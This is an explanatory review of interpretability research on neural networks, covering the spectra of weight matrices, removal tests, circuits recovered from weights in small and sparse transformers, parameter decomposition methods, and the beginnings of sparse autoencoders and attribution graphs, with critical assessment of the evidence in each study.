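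This is direct evidence that a direction can pass the tests and still be useful. But in a network trained with 40% of its labels shuffled, removing about 90% of the singular values raised accuracy on new images by up to 2.5 percentage points. Staats and colleagues gained up to 6% by also correcting the remaining values, which noise had inflated. In the example above, this correction would turn 3.33 back into 3. The combined method didn't help networks trained far past the point of fitting their data, probably because the rule and the memorised labels had become mixed together.

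Learned content can be even harder to detect in lazy networks, whose weights barely change during training and still look random afterward. Thamm and colleagues trained one that reached 50.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10. When they replaced the trained weights of its second hidden layer with the starting weights, accuracy fell to 42.3%, so about eight percentage points depended on changes that tests on the full matrix couldn't detect. Subtracting the starting weights, which isn't possible with only the finished model, revealed these changes as a few strong directions on top of a random bulk.

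### The dispute over heavy tails

In 2021 Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney argued that only small or older networks have a bulk of noise with a clear edge and a few learned directions beyond it. In state-of-the-art networks, they reported, the number of large singular values falls off gradually, as a power law, with no edge separating signal from noise. If λ is a squared singular value, its density is proportional to λ^−α. With α = 3, a quarter as many squared singular values exceed 20 as exceed 10. Martin and Mahoney compared these spectra to those of matrices with heavy-tailed entries, in which extreme values are common. In later work, they and their colleagues used the fitted α to judge, without running a network on any data, how well it had trained.

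If the tail of the singular values follows a power law, any cutoff between bulk and outliers is arbitrary, and so is a claim that most of a matrix is noise. Thamm and colleagues therefore tested for a power law. A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, so its slope should stay the same throughout the tail. They measured the slope around each point with the Hill estimator, and in most of their networks it kept changing. In one layer of VGG19, the exponent was about one for moderately large singular values and about two for the largest.

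A separate statistical test gave similar results. Thamm and colleagues rejected a pure power law for six of eight layers, either because it fitted too poorly or because a power law with a cutoff at high values fitted significantly better. They accepted it for only one convolutional layer of a small network and one layer of AlexNet.

Thamm and colleagues agree that the spectra have heavy tails and dispute only that a single exponent describes them. They call the fitted exponent a heuristic tool. As a heuristic, the exponent could still track quality, but it would no longer support the stronger claim that trained weights belong to a known class of heavy-tailed random matrices.

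More recent evidence suggests that neither description is complete. *Diffract* (Borodin, Krylova and colleagues, 2026) tracked the spectra of language models with the OLMo 2 design during training. After 20 billion tokens, the attention heads of a 1-billion-parameter model began to form a power-law tail, as Martin and Mahoney would predict. By 100 billion tokens, the spectra had outliers and several narrow peaks that fitted neither a power law nor the Marchenko-Pastur law. Models with 7 and 13 billion parameters showed the same peaks after several trillion tokens.

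The feedforward matrices stayed closer to a power law, but the fit got worse with more training, even as the models improved. Borodin and colleagues conclude that a power-law tail is necessary for good performance but not sufficient. Their evidence that it is necessary is weak, since they saw the tail appear early in models that then kept improving. The exponent was also little help in ranking attention heads. When they trained models further on mathematics and then returned heads to their earlier state, one after another, choosing the order by spectral measures such as the exponent worked about as well as choosing it at random.

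The same study shows that any test that looks only at singular values can miss what a model has learned. Further training on mathematics hardly changed the singular values, and when Borodin and colleagues put the old values back into the newly trained matrices, the models performed as well as they had with the new ones. The models had learned by changing the singular vectors, which such a test ignores.

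### Language models

In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) examined the language models BERT, Pythia (410 million parameters) and Llama 3.1 8B. In all three, query matrices had many singular values above the Marchenko-Pastur range, while attention-output matrices stayed much closer to it. They scaled the expected range to each matrix's own weights, so a matrix whose weights had only grown or shrunk overall would not have counted as structured.

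To test whether the outliers were related to language, the researchers ran text through the models and computed the directions along which each layer's inputs vary. They then compared these directions with the matrix's singular vectors. In one of BERT's feedforward matrices, singular vectors outside the noise range had matches above 0.5, where 1 would be a perfect match. The best match for a random direction in 768 dimensions would be only about 0.12. Vectors inside the noise range had much weaker matches than those outside it. This is better evidence than the spectrum alone, because it connects the outliers to data that wasn't used to find them.

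Attention heads can produce structured output even when their output matrix is near-random, because its product with the value matrix can still have structure. The pattern also varies with depth and over training. In Pythia, the output matrix in block 10 matched the input directions early in training and later lost the match, whereas the one in block 15 kept some of it.

Outliers also appeared below the noise range, which is possible only in matrices that aren't square, because a square noise matrix already has singular values close to zero. A 4,096 by 1,024 noise matrix has none below 0.5, so a direction with a value of 0.2 stands out. Training may have weakened that direction so that the layer ignores certain inputs.

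Staats and colleagues tested this by removing singular values from Pythia in groups of 10% and measuring perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Removing the largest 10% did the most damage in every type of matrix. In the feedforward matrices, however, removing the smallest 10% did more damage than removing 10% from the middle. The rule from the image networks, that the smallest singular values are the safest to remove, therefore does not hold for these matrices.

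They also removed the smallest tenth of the singular values from BERT, either before or after fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task. On a set of yes-or-no questions, final accuracy was normal when they removed the values before fine-tuning but fell sharply when they removed them afterwards. They conclude that fine-tuning works mainly through small singular values, and they warn that compressing a model after alignment training could undo that training. But only a network that trains after the removal has a chance to repair the damage, which could also explain the difference in accuracy. The comparison can't separate the two explanations, and the warning about alignment is speculation because nobody tested it.

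### Damage doesn't prove learning

A drop in accuracy in a removal test doesn't prove that the removed directions were learned, because removing directions from untrained layers can also lower accuracy. Staats and colleagues demonstrate this in an appendix. They trained one image network normally and a similar one with its first two layers frozen at their random starting values. The normal network reached 53.5% accuracy and the frozen one reached 46%. The researchers then removed directions from those two layers in each network until the remaining singular values added up to a fifth of their original total. The normal network still scored 50%, while the frozen one fell to random guessing.

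Training had not changed the frozen layers. The later layers had learned to use the random layers' output, and they failed when it changed. A removal test therefore shows that a network relies on a direction, but not that training put it there.

The problem affects the most striking result on language models. In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) sorted the singular values of 11 models into outliers and bulk. When they removed all the outliers from the attention matrices of Mistral-7B, its scores fell almost to chance. In other models, they removed a randomly chosen part of the bulk, usually with much less effect. The table shows their results on HellaSwag and MMLU, two multiple-choice tests where guessing scores about 25%. The share removed is measured as a fraction of each matrix's summed squared singular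 values. For the bulk, this share is an estimate based on the paper's averages.

| Model | What the researchers removed | Share removed | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | outliers, all attention matrices | 44–88% | 81.4 → 25.6 | 62.7 → 26.9 |
| LLaMA-1-7B | part of the bulk, all attention matrices | 5–8% | 76.1 → 75.4 | 35.2 → 29.2 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | part of the bulk, all attention matrices | 7–11% | 76.0 → 71.0 | 45.8 → 32.9 |
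| LLaMA-3-8B | part of the bulk, value matrices only | 15% | 82.1 → 64.9 | 66.0 → 25.4 |

Dewage and colleagues conclude that the outliers hold a dominant part of what the model learned, but their comparison doesn't support this well. They removed outliers from Mistral and bulk singular values from LLaMA-1 and LLaMA-2. They matched the number of bulk values removed to the number of outliers, or to three quarters of it, but didn't match their size. Mistral lost most of its query, key and output matrices, while the LLaMA models lost about a tenth of theirs or less. Almost any network would probably fail after losing as much as Mistral did, including the one with frozen random layers.

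The LLaMA-3 result is even harder to reconcile with their account. Removing about a quarter of the bulk directions from the value matrices alone reduced MMLU accuracy to chance. This may be partly due to the shape of these matrices. In LLaMA-3, several query heads share one value head, so each value matrix has only 1,024 singular values, and a noise matrix of this shape has no weak directions that could be removed with little effect. Dewage and colleagues say that the bulk contains learned structure, and that averaging over several random choices of bulk would strengthen the comparison.

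Their cutoff for outliers is also questionable. In Mistral, it classified about a third of all attention singular values as outliers. The method estimates the noise level from the median squared singular value, but its formula fits square matrices poorly and puts the noise level far too low. Combined with the usual formula for the upper edge, it would classify about 31% of the singular values of a pure-noise matrix as outliers, and these would hold 72% of the total squared size. The value matrices of LLaMA-2 are barely distinguishable from noise by this measure, with 34% outliers holding 79%.

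The error is smaller for long, narrow matrices. Pure noise in the shape of LLaMA-3's value matrices would give about 13% outliers, while the real matrices had 21%. Dewage and colleagues report that value matrices have far fewer outliers in models whose attention heads share them, and suggest that learned structure is more spread out in those matrices. At least part of the difference comes from the smaller matrices and the cutoff. For the Mistral result, this means that the researchers removed much of the bulk along with the true outliers, but it doesn't make the result wrong.

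### Removing a hundredth instead of a third

Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026) removed a narrower set of directions, with better controls, in *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models*. They chose nine to twelve middle layers of each model based on the weights, before measuring any performance, and removed only the strongest 1% of directions in those layers. For an attention head with 128 directions, that meant two. These directions held 31% to 41% of the matrices' total squared size.

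The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Phi-3-Mini, and the researchers tested each on five sets of reasoning questions. For a control, they subtracted a change of exactly the same size and rank, but in random directions. Removing the real directions did more damage in all 20 combinations of model and test, and the difference was statistically significant in 18. Here are the average scores for Llama after changes to the query and key matrices:

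| Change to the query and key matrices | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9 |
| Remove the strongest 1% | 35.1 |
| Subtract an equally large random change | 54.8 |
| Remove the weakest 1% | 57.3 |
| Replace the strongest 1% with random directions of equal strength | 50.9 |

Llama's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell further the more the strongest directions were weakened. It scored 57.8 with them intact, 46.8 with them at half strength, and 32.7 without them. Removing the weakest half of all directions barely changed the score, which was 57.9. These results fit the early image results. They concern only query and key matrices in selected layers, so they don't conflict with the importance of small singular values in feedforward matrices.

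The random control rules out the size of the change as an explanation, but it is a weak control because a layer's inputs vary mainly along certain directions, which a random change will mostly miss. Removing a direction along which the inputs vary a lot would do damage even if that direction had come from the starting weights.

The last row of the table is puzzling because replacing the strongest learned directions eliminates them just as removal does, yet the score is almost 16 points higher. Shihab and colleagues take the result as evidence that the learned orientation matters, since the replacement did more damage than the random change. But if the model needed what those directions contained, random substitutes shouldn't restore most of its performance. A loss of overall strength doesn't explain the result either, because when the researchers scaled up the remaining weights to compensate,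 the GSM8K score stayed at 31.9. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the average loss from removing these directions, with 22.8 points in one table and 19.5 in another.

The damage was also selective. Removing the strongest query and key directions lowered the GSM8K score by 25 points but raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by only 0.10. The score fell by 11.8 points on a test of tracking people and objects through a long text, and by 1.9 on a test of everyday common sense. In a sample of 400 problems, the share of answers that attached a number to the wrong person or quantity rose from 12% to 33%. Shihab and colleagues suggest that these directions help the model find the right earlier token and connect it to the right name. A spectrum can't confirm this, because it measures a direction's strength without showing how the model uses it.

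## Computations recovered from the weights themselves

To find out what a network computes, researchers have to trace what each weight multiplies, where the product goes and which later weights use it. They can then test their account by deleting everything that supposedly doesn't matter, writing equivalent weights themselves, or predicting mistakes they haven't yet seen the network make.

### From edges to curves

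The easiest weights to read are in the first layer of an image network. They multiply the red, green and blue values of pixels, so researchers can display them as small pictures. Many form filters that detect edges. A simplified filter that uses only brightness has three rows of (−1, 0, 1). It gives 3 on a patch whose right column is bright (1) and whose other columns are dark (0). It gives 0 on an evenly bright patch, because the positive and negative weights cancel. It gives −3 on the mirror image of the first patch, which ReLU turns into 0. A neuron with these weights therefore responds to vertical edges whose right side is brighter.

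Weights in deeper layers multiply the outputs of other neurons, so reading them requires knowing what those neurons respond to. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, argued that researchers could still find meaningful algorithms in these weights by studying how neurons connect. They worked on InceptionV1, an image network that Google had released several years earlier. Some of its neurons respond to curves of a particular orientation. *Curve Detectors* presented these neurons as slightly more complex than edge filters and a good test case, partly because artificial curves are easy to generate.

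A curve is a chain of short lines whose angle changes steadily. To detect an arch, a neuron needs positive weights from detectors of rising lines on its left, horizontal lines at the top and falling lines on its right. It also needs negative weights from detectors of lines that cut across the arch. The curve neurons in InceptionV1 follow this pattern, and those that detect curves at different orientations have roughly the same weights, rotated.

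Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested this account in *Curve Circuits* by writing a network's weights by hand, without any training, so that they combined lines and edges in the way the account describes. They then showed synthetic curves to both this network and the trained one. The handwritten neurons responded much like the trained ones across a range of radii and orientations. This is a much harder test than attaching plausible labels to neurons, because a wrong account of the weights would be unlikely to produce working curve detectors. But the comparison used only synthetic curves, so the neurons might still respond differently to photographs.

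The handwritten version also leaves out whatever the smaller weights do. *Visualizing Weights* explains that researchers generally picked out the largest weights because a neuron has too many small ones to inspect. The paper leaves open how much they contribute to the computation.

To see how a neuron depends on neurons two layers back, researchers often multiply neighbouring weight matrices together, but this ignores the nonlinear function in between. In InceptionV1, the method fails for neurons that detect a boundary between fine and smooth texture, whichever side the fine texture is on. Let x be the amount of fine texture on the left and y the amount on the right. In simplified form, one neuron computes ReLU(x − y), a second computes ReLU(y − x), and the boundary neuron adds the two. If we multiply the weights and ignore ReLU, x gets a total weight of 1 − 1 = 0, and so does y. The boundary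 neuron then seems to depend on neither, even though it outputs 1 when x = 1 and y = 0.

### Addition on a circle

Neel Nanda and colleagues gave a much more complete account of a small transformer in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). The network adds two numbers modulo 113, so it outputs the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. The researchers trained it on about 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually learned to answer the rest correctly.

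The network treats numbers as positions on a circle, like hours on a clock. It represents a number a by the cosine and sine of an angle wa, where w is 360° × k / 113. The whole number k is the frequency, or how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 go around the circle. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, which the network can do with two trigonometric identities:

- cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
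- sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The network doesn't need a separate step for the remainder, because a full turn ends where it began. The output weights then compare the result with every possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This score is exactly 1 for the right answer and lower for all the others.

Take 3 + 5 modulo 7, where the right answer is 1. With a frequency of 1, each number lies 51.4° further around the circle than the one before. The cosine and sine are −0.90 and 0.43 for the number 3, and −0.22 and −0.97 for the number 5. The identities give

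- cosine of the sum: (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97) = 0.62
- sine of the sum: (0.43)(−0.22) + (−0.90)(−0.97) = 0.78

These are the cosine and sine of 51.4°, the position of the number 1. The scores for all seven answers, at three different frequencies, are

| Answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
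| Frequency 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 3 | −0.90 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Total | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

One frequency is enough to pick the right answer, but only by a small margin. Modulo 113, the right answer would score 1 and the closest wrong answers 0.998. The trained network used five frequencies, which widens the gap because an answer that comes close at one frequency usually scores badly at another.

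The identities require products of two inputs, and a ReLU layer can't multiply exactly. But four ReLU neurons can compute |x + y| − |x − y|, which has the same sign as the product xy and grows with it. Attention also helps, because it multiplies one token's values by an attention weight that depends on another token.

None of this is visible in the raw weights. The embedding matrix turns each number into a list and has one column per number. Each row is a mixture of several waves that looks like noise. Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform to the rows, which splits a list of values into waves of different frequencies. Only a few of the 56 possible frequencies were strong, and the same ones appeared in the weights that lead from the neurons to the answers.

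The researchers also ran their removal tests on frequencies instead of neurons. Removing one of the five main frequencies from the network's outputs raised the loss sharply. Removing everything except those five lowered the loss, so the rest was mostly noise left over from training. This is better evidence than a removal test on singular directions, because the trigonometric account had predicted which parts would matter and why.

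A Fourier transform was a natural choice for modular addition because mathematicians already describe the task in terms of circles. For most of what a language model does, nobody knows in advance which change of coordinates would make the weights readable.

### Continuing a repeated sequence

Attention partly avoids the problem of coordinates. The individual entries of the query and key matrices are largely arbitrary, but the product of the two matrices determines the attention scores. Likewise, the product of the output and value matrices determines what a token adds to the stream when another token attends to it. Unlike in the boundary detector, no nonlinear function comes between the two matrices in either pair, so multiplying them loses nothing.

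In 2021, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic used these products to study small transformers with attention but no feedforward blocks. In two-layer models they found induction heads, which continue a sequence that has already appeared in the text. After "red fox saw red", an induction head makes "fox" more likely as the next word.

This takes two attention heads in successive layers. Suppose the code for "red" is (1, 0, 0), the code for "fox" is (0, 1, 0) and the code for "saw" is (0, 0, 1). The head in the first layer attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's code into a separate part of the stream:

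| Position | Token | Code of this token | Code of the previous token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | fox | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 3 | saw | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 4 | red | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |

The induction head is in the second layer. Its query-key product compares the current token's own code with the previous-token code at each position. At position 4 the current token is "red", and the only position that follows a "red" is position 2. If a match scores 5 points, the four scores are 0, 5, 0 and 0. Attention turns scores into shares by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total, which gives position 2 a share of e⁵ / (e⁵ + 3), or 98%. The value-output product then copies the code of the token at each position, in proportion to its share. The result is about (0.01, 0.98, 0.01), so the model predicts "fox".

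Because a trained model doesn't keep these codes in separate slots, Elhage and colleagues multiplied all the matrices along the route from the embedding through the first head to the second head's query-key product. This gives a table with a row and a column for each token in the vocabulary. In an induction head, the high values tend to lie where a token's row crosses its own column, as the account predicts. They also tested the heads on repeated sequences of random tokens. These sequences have no grammar or meaning, so a model can predict the second copy only by looking back at the first.

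This method is exact only for models without feedforward blocks, and even then only if the normalization steps between layers are ignored. In an ordinary transformer, much of the second layer's input has passed through a nonlinear function, so the products describe only some of the routes to that layer.

### Training a model to have readable weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) changed the training instead of looking for better coordinates. They trained GPT-2-style transformers to predict Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero, and they kept fewer entries as training went on. In their sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then had few connections, which made the models less likely to spread one concept over many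 neurons.

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model must choose between two next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark at the end of a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of nodes that could do it. A node is a neuron or a single channel through which a block reads or writes, and an edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. They froze every node outside the set at its average activation and required the nodes in the set to reach a loss of 0.15, which means a typical probability of about 86% for the right token. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

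The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first feedforward block, one neuron is positive for both kinds of opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second neuron's signal as its value. The last token therefore attends to the opening mark and receives a positive number if the string should end with a double mark, or a negative number if it should end with a single one.

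Deleting everything except the circuits preserved performance on these tasks, and deleting only the circuits severely damaged it. A stronger test came from a circuit that determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. According to Gao and colleagues, an attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether this average is high enough for a nested list. After ten tokens, the average is 0.1 for one open bracket and 0.2 for two. But after 20 tokens, two open brackets also average 0.1, so the circuit should treat a long nested list like a short flat one.

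The complete model made this mistake. It also closed a flat list with two brackets when the researchers put unmatched opening brackets in an earlier comment. Long lists also misled dense models of similar ability. The account of the weights predicted errors on inputs that the researchers hadn't used to find the circuit, which a removal test alone can't do.

Reading a circuit still took a researcher about a day, and some circuits were less clean. The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of the string circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The six channels of the bracket circuit have 283 edges, and components left out of the researchers' description add another 1,217. Gao and colleagues think somebody could find the string circuit from the weights alone, but they doubt this would work for the bracket circuit.

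Sparse models have more readable weights, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same ability. At a fixed size, making a model sparser makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. They don't expect anyone to train a leading model this way.

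They also tried to use sparse models to explain existing dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a four-layer dense model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. In the sparse model, they changed the signal for a double quotation mark into the signal for a single one and sent the change across a bridge. The dense model then became far more likely to end the string with a single mark. A similar change had a weaker effect on a task where the model chose between a colon and a new line. These results suggest that the dense model represents the type of quotation mark in a direction the bridge found, but they don't show that its weights contain the same nine-edge circuit.

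Other evidence suggests that single weights in dense models remain much harder to interpret. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applied the same procedure to sparse models and to dense ones such as Pythia-70m. It found explanations for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models, but not in the dense ones. The explained fraction of all weights in a sparse model is higher, but only because it includes the zeros, which need no explanation.

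### Splitting finished weights into parts

Another option for an already trained dense model is to split its weight matrices into simpler pieces. The singular value decomposition does this, but it often gives the wrong pieces. The pentagon matrix from the superposition example has only two singular values, so the decomposition gives two pieces, and each mixes all five features. The two values are also equal, at 1.58, so the choice of pieces is arbitrary. A more useful split has five pieces, each containing one feature's column and zeros elsewhere.

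Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, introduced a method, SPD, that can find such a split. It writes each matrix as a sum of pieces of the form uvᵀ, like the single rule added to a noise matrix in the previous section, and allows more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns. For every input, small helper networks estimate how important each piece is, from 0 to 1. SPD then multiplies each piece by a random number between its importance and 1. A piece with importance 1 stays whole, and a piece with importance 0 can shrink by any amount or vanish. In simplified form, training minimises

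loss = (original weights − sum of pieces)² + β₁ × change in output + β₂ × total importance

where β₁ and β₂ are numbers that the researchers choose. The first term makes the pieces add up to the real weights. The second punishes removals that change what the network does, and the third pushes the method to use as few pieces as possible on each input.

Removing pieces in random combinations can reveal effects that cancel when the pieces are removed together. Suppose one piece adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removed all the supposedly useless pieces at once would not detect that these two matter. Removing only one changes the output by 3, which shows that the network's result depends on both.

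On the pentagon, Bushnaq and colleagues gave SPD 20 pieces. Five matched the five columns almost perfectly in direction and length, and the others shrank to nearly nothing. In a harder toy model that computes 100 functions with only 50 neurons, SPD split the input weights into 100 pieces, one per function, but left the output weights as a single block. An earlier method from an overlapping team had split the output weights into about 100 pieces. The researchers think the single block is right because it reproduces the network more cleanly. But they had been unsure what the right answer was, so the output weights aren't a test against a known solution.

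Its newest successor is adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD, which Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied to a whole language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Besides trying random removals, VPD searches among the pieces that are supposed to be unimportant for the removals that do the most damage. It also adds a penalty that encourages pieces to be active on few inputs. The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as Llama-2-7B. VPD splits the roughly 28 million parameters that lie outside the embedding.

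VPD split the model's 24 matrices into about 10,000 working pieces, and an average token used 205 of them. When the researchers allowed between half and four times as many pieces, the number in use hardly changed. This suggests the number depends on the network, not just on the method's settings.

Some of the pieces revealed computations that are spread across several attention heads. One head in the model's second layer attends mostly to the previous token, like the first head in the induction example. But VPD found a query piece and a key piece that together produce this behaviour in several heads at once, so studying one head at a time would have split a single mechanism into several parts. The two pieces matter for more than 96% of tokens, and their effect is strongest at short distances. The query piece was the only one in the layer whose removal greatly reduced attention to recent tokens.

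### Six pieces or 150

The researchers also traced single predictions. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They looked for the smallest set of pieces that would still predict "her", first without the adversarial search and then with it.

| Pieces kept | Probability of "her" with only these pieces | Probability after adversarial removals |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
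| 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

Four of the six pieces carry information about femaleness from "princess" to "lost", and the other two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. When the researchers removed one of the four from the complete model, the model's top prediction changed to "his". The same six pieces also predict "her" after "The lady lost".

But six pieces alone predict "her" more confidently than the whole model does. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that the small set leaves out pieces that favor other words, or that suppress those pieces. If an adversary restores some of the missing pieces, fully or in part, the prediction fails. In an Alignment Forum post about their paper, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they write that this casts doubt on circuits found by most other methods.

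The warning is relevant to OpenAI's sparse circuits because Gao and colleagues also freeze everything outside a circuit at once, which can hide interactions between the frozen parts. Their bracket circuit has independent support from the errors they predicted on long lists, but most of their 20 circuits do not.

The figure of 150 depends on how hard the adversary searches, which for this test was only four optimization steps, so it isn't the true size of the mechanism either. With longer searches, the decomposition of the whole model breaks down. The researchers measured how far the damaged model's predictions differed from the original's using KL divergence, which is zero for identical predictions. It was 0.83 after 20 steps and 40.2 after 320. They argue that complete resistance to the adversary may not be desirable, because an adversary can add up many small interference effects that would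 never combine in normal use, but they don't know how much resistance is enough.

The pieces are precise enough for simple edits by hand. Bushnaq and colleagues took one piece that responds to the eyes of a text emoticon, such as a colon, and changed its output so that the model would complete the emoticon with an "o", a surprised face. This worked, with some side effects on other text. A small trained correction to the same matrix had fewer side effects when trained on 947 examples. With 10 examples, it did better than the hand edit on nearby text but worse elsewhere. The researchers acknowledge that they chose emoticons because a few pieces seemed to handle nothing else.

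The announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, in a version narrated on LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), describes the approach as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale", but the published evidence is limited to one small language model whose decomposition fails under longer searches. A commenter in the paper's LessWrong discussion also points out that the method would have trouble separating many circuits in one layer if the model used all of them on every token.

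### How much of a model these accounts cover

The account of modular addition covers nearly everything its network does, but that network performs only this one task. In the sparse models, Gao and colleagues found circuits for 20 two-way choices and analyzed three of them by hand. They were confident about the string circuit and reasonably confident about the bracket circuit, but had only a rough account of the third, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string.

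VPD is the only one of these methods whose coverage researchers have measured over all the text a language model handles. The original model's loss was 2.71. The loss was 2.72 with all of VPD's pieces and 2.94 with only the pieces that VPD marks as important for each token. This reduced model typically gives the correct next token about 79% as much probability as the original does (e^−0.23 ≈ 0.79). The original reached a loss of 2.94 after 11.8% of its training, so by that measure the reduced model is missing most of what the original learned afterwards.

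Both figures measure how well the selected pieces reproduce the model, not how well anyone understands those pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues followed a few routes through the 150 pieces behind "her" and did not try to explain the rest. Their diagrams show how strongly one piece influences another on a particular sentence, but they don't contain enough information to compute the model's answer.

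## Features found in activations, and the same tests on untrained networks

So far, researchers have interpreted weights directly only in small or specially trained models. For deployed models, they mostly start from activations, which they can record for millions of tokens, and look for directions with a recognisable meaning.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A layer's activation for one token is a list x of n numbers. In superposition, x is roughly a sum of a few directions from a much larger set. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that tries to find this set. It has two steps:

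- encoder: z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
- decoder: x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The list z is many times longer than x, and its entries are called latents. Each column of W_dec is the direction that belongs to one latent, and together the columns form a dictionary. The output x̂ should be close to x, although only a few latents are above zero. The standard training loss is

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of all latents)

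The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second punishes activity, and the researchers choose its weight λ.

The penalty matters when several descriptions fit equally well. In the superposition example with five pentagon directions, the activation (2, 0) is twice the first direction. The autoencoder could describe it as 2 × direction 1, or as 3.24 × direction 2 plus 3.24 × direction 5, whose vertical parts cancel. Both are exact, but the penalty is 2λ for the first and 6.47λ for the second, so training pushes the autoencoder towards the first.

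The penalty also distorts the result. If only direction 1 is active, with strength 2, and the autoencoder assigns it strength z, the loss is (2 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 2 − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, the autoencoder gives 1.8 instead of 2, and it misses any feature weaker than 0.2. A larger λ makes the description shorter and the reconstruction worse. TopK autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latents, but choosing k involves the same tradeoff.

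Researchers usually measure reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a method that always outputs the average activation.

### Labels and automatic scores

Training produces directions without labels, and there are tens of thousands of latents, so researchers use a language model to label them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) follows a typical procedure. GPT-4o-mini is given up to 15 of the passages that activate a latent most strongly and writes a short description. A second copy of GPT-4o-mini then gets the description and 100 passages, half of which activate the latent, and predicts which ones do. The score is the share it gets right, so guessing gives 0.5.

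A high score means the description predicts when the latent is active. The network may still not use the latent's direction, and that direction may have existed before training.

### Following one answer through a production model

An autoencoder describes what a layer's activations contain, but not how the network computed them. In *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers replaced the feedforward blocks with a cross-layer transcoder. This is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but instead of copying its input, it uses the input of each block to predict the output of that block and all later ones, as Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* explains. For a particular prompt, researchers can add back the transcoder's errors so that the feedforward outputs match the original model's.

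They then calculate how strongly each input token, active latent and error term directly affects later latents and the possible next words. The resulting diagram is called an attribution graph. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* computes these graphs for other models and lets users test a graph by changing a latent's value.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answered "Austin". The graph contained a route from Dallas through latents for Texas to Austin, although "Texas" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas latents with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

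The replacement test is needed because a graph can match the model's answers and still get the steps wrong. *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a LessWrong post, shows this in a toy model with a known circuit. If A causes B and B causes C, a cross-layer transcoder's graph can have separate arrows from A to B and from A to C, because the transcoder's early latents write directly to every later layer. The sparsity penalty can even reward this. This error would hide a step like Texas rather than add a false one, so it gives more reason to distrust short graphs than long ones.

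### Swapping a spider for an ant

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, started from the labels. For every token in the vocabulary, they calculated which direction in a given layer makes the model more likely to produce that token, either immediately or later. They first averaged, over 1,000 prompts, how a small change in layer ℓ changes the final layer:

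J_ℓ = average of ∂(final activation) / ∂(activation in layer ℓ)

Each row of W_U J_ℓ is the direction for one token, where W_U is the matrix that turns the final activation into a score for each token. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens.

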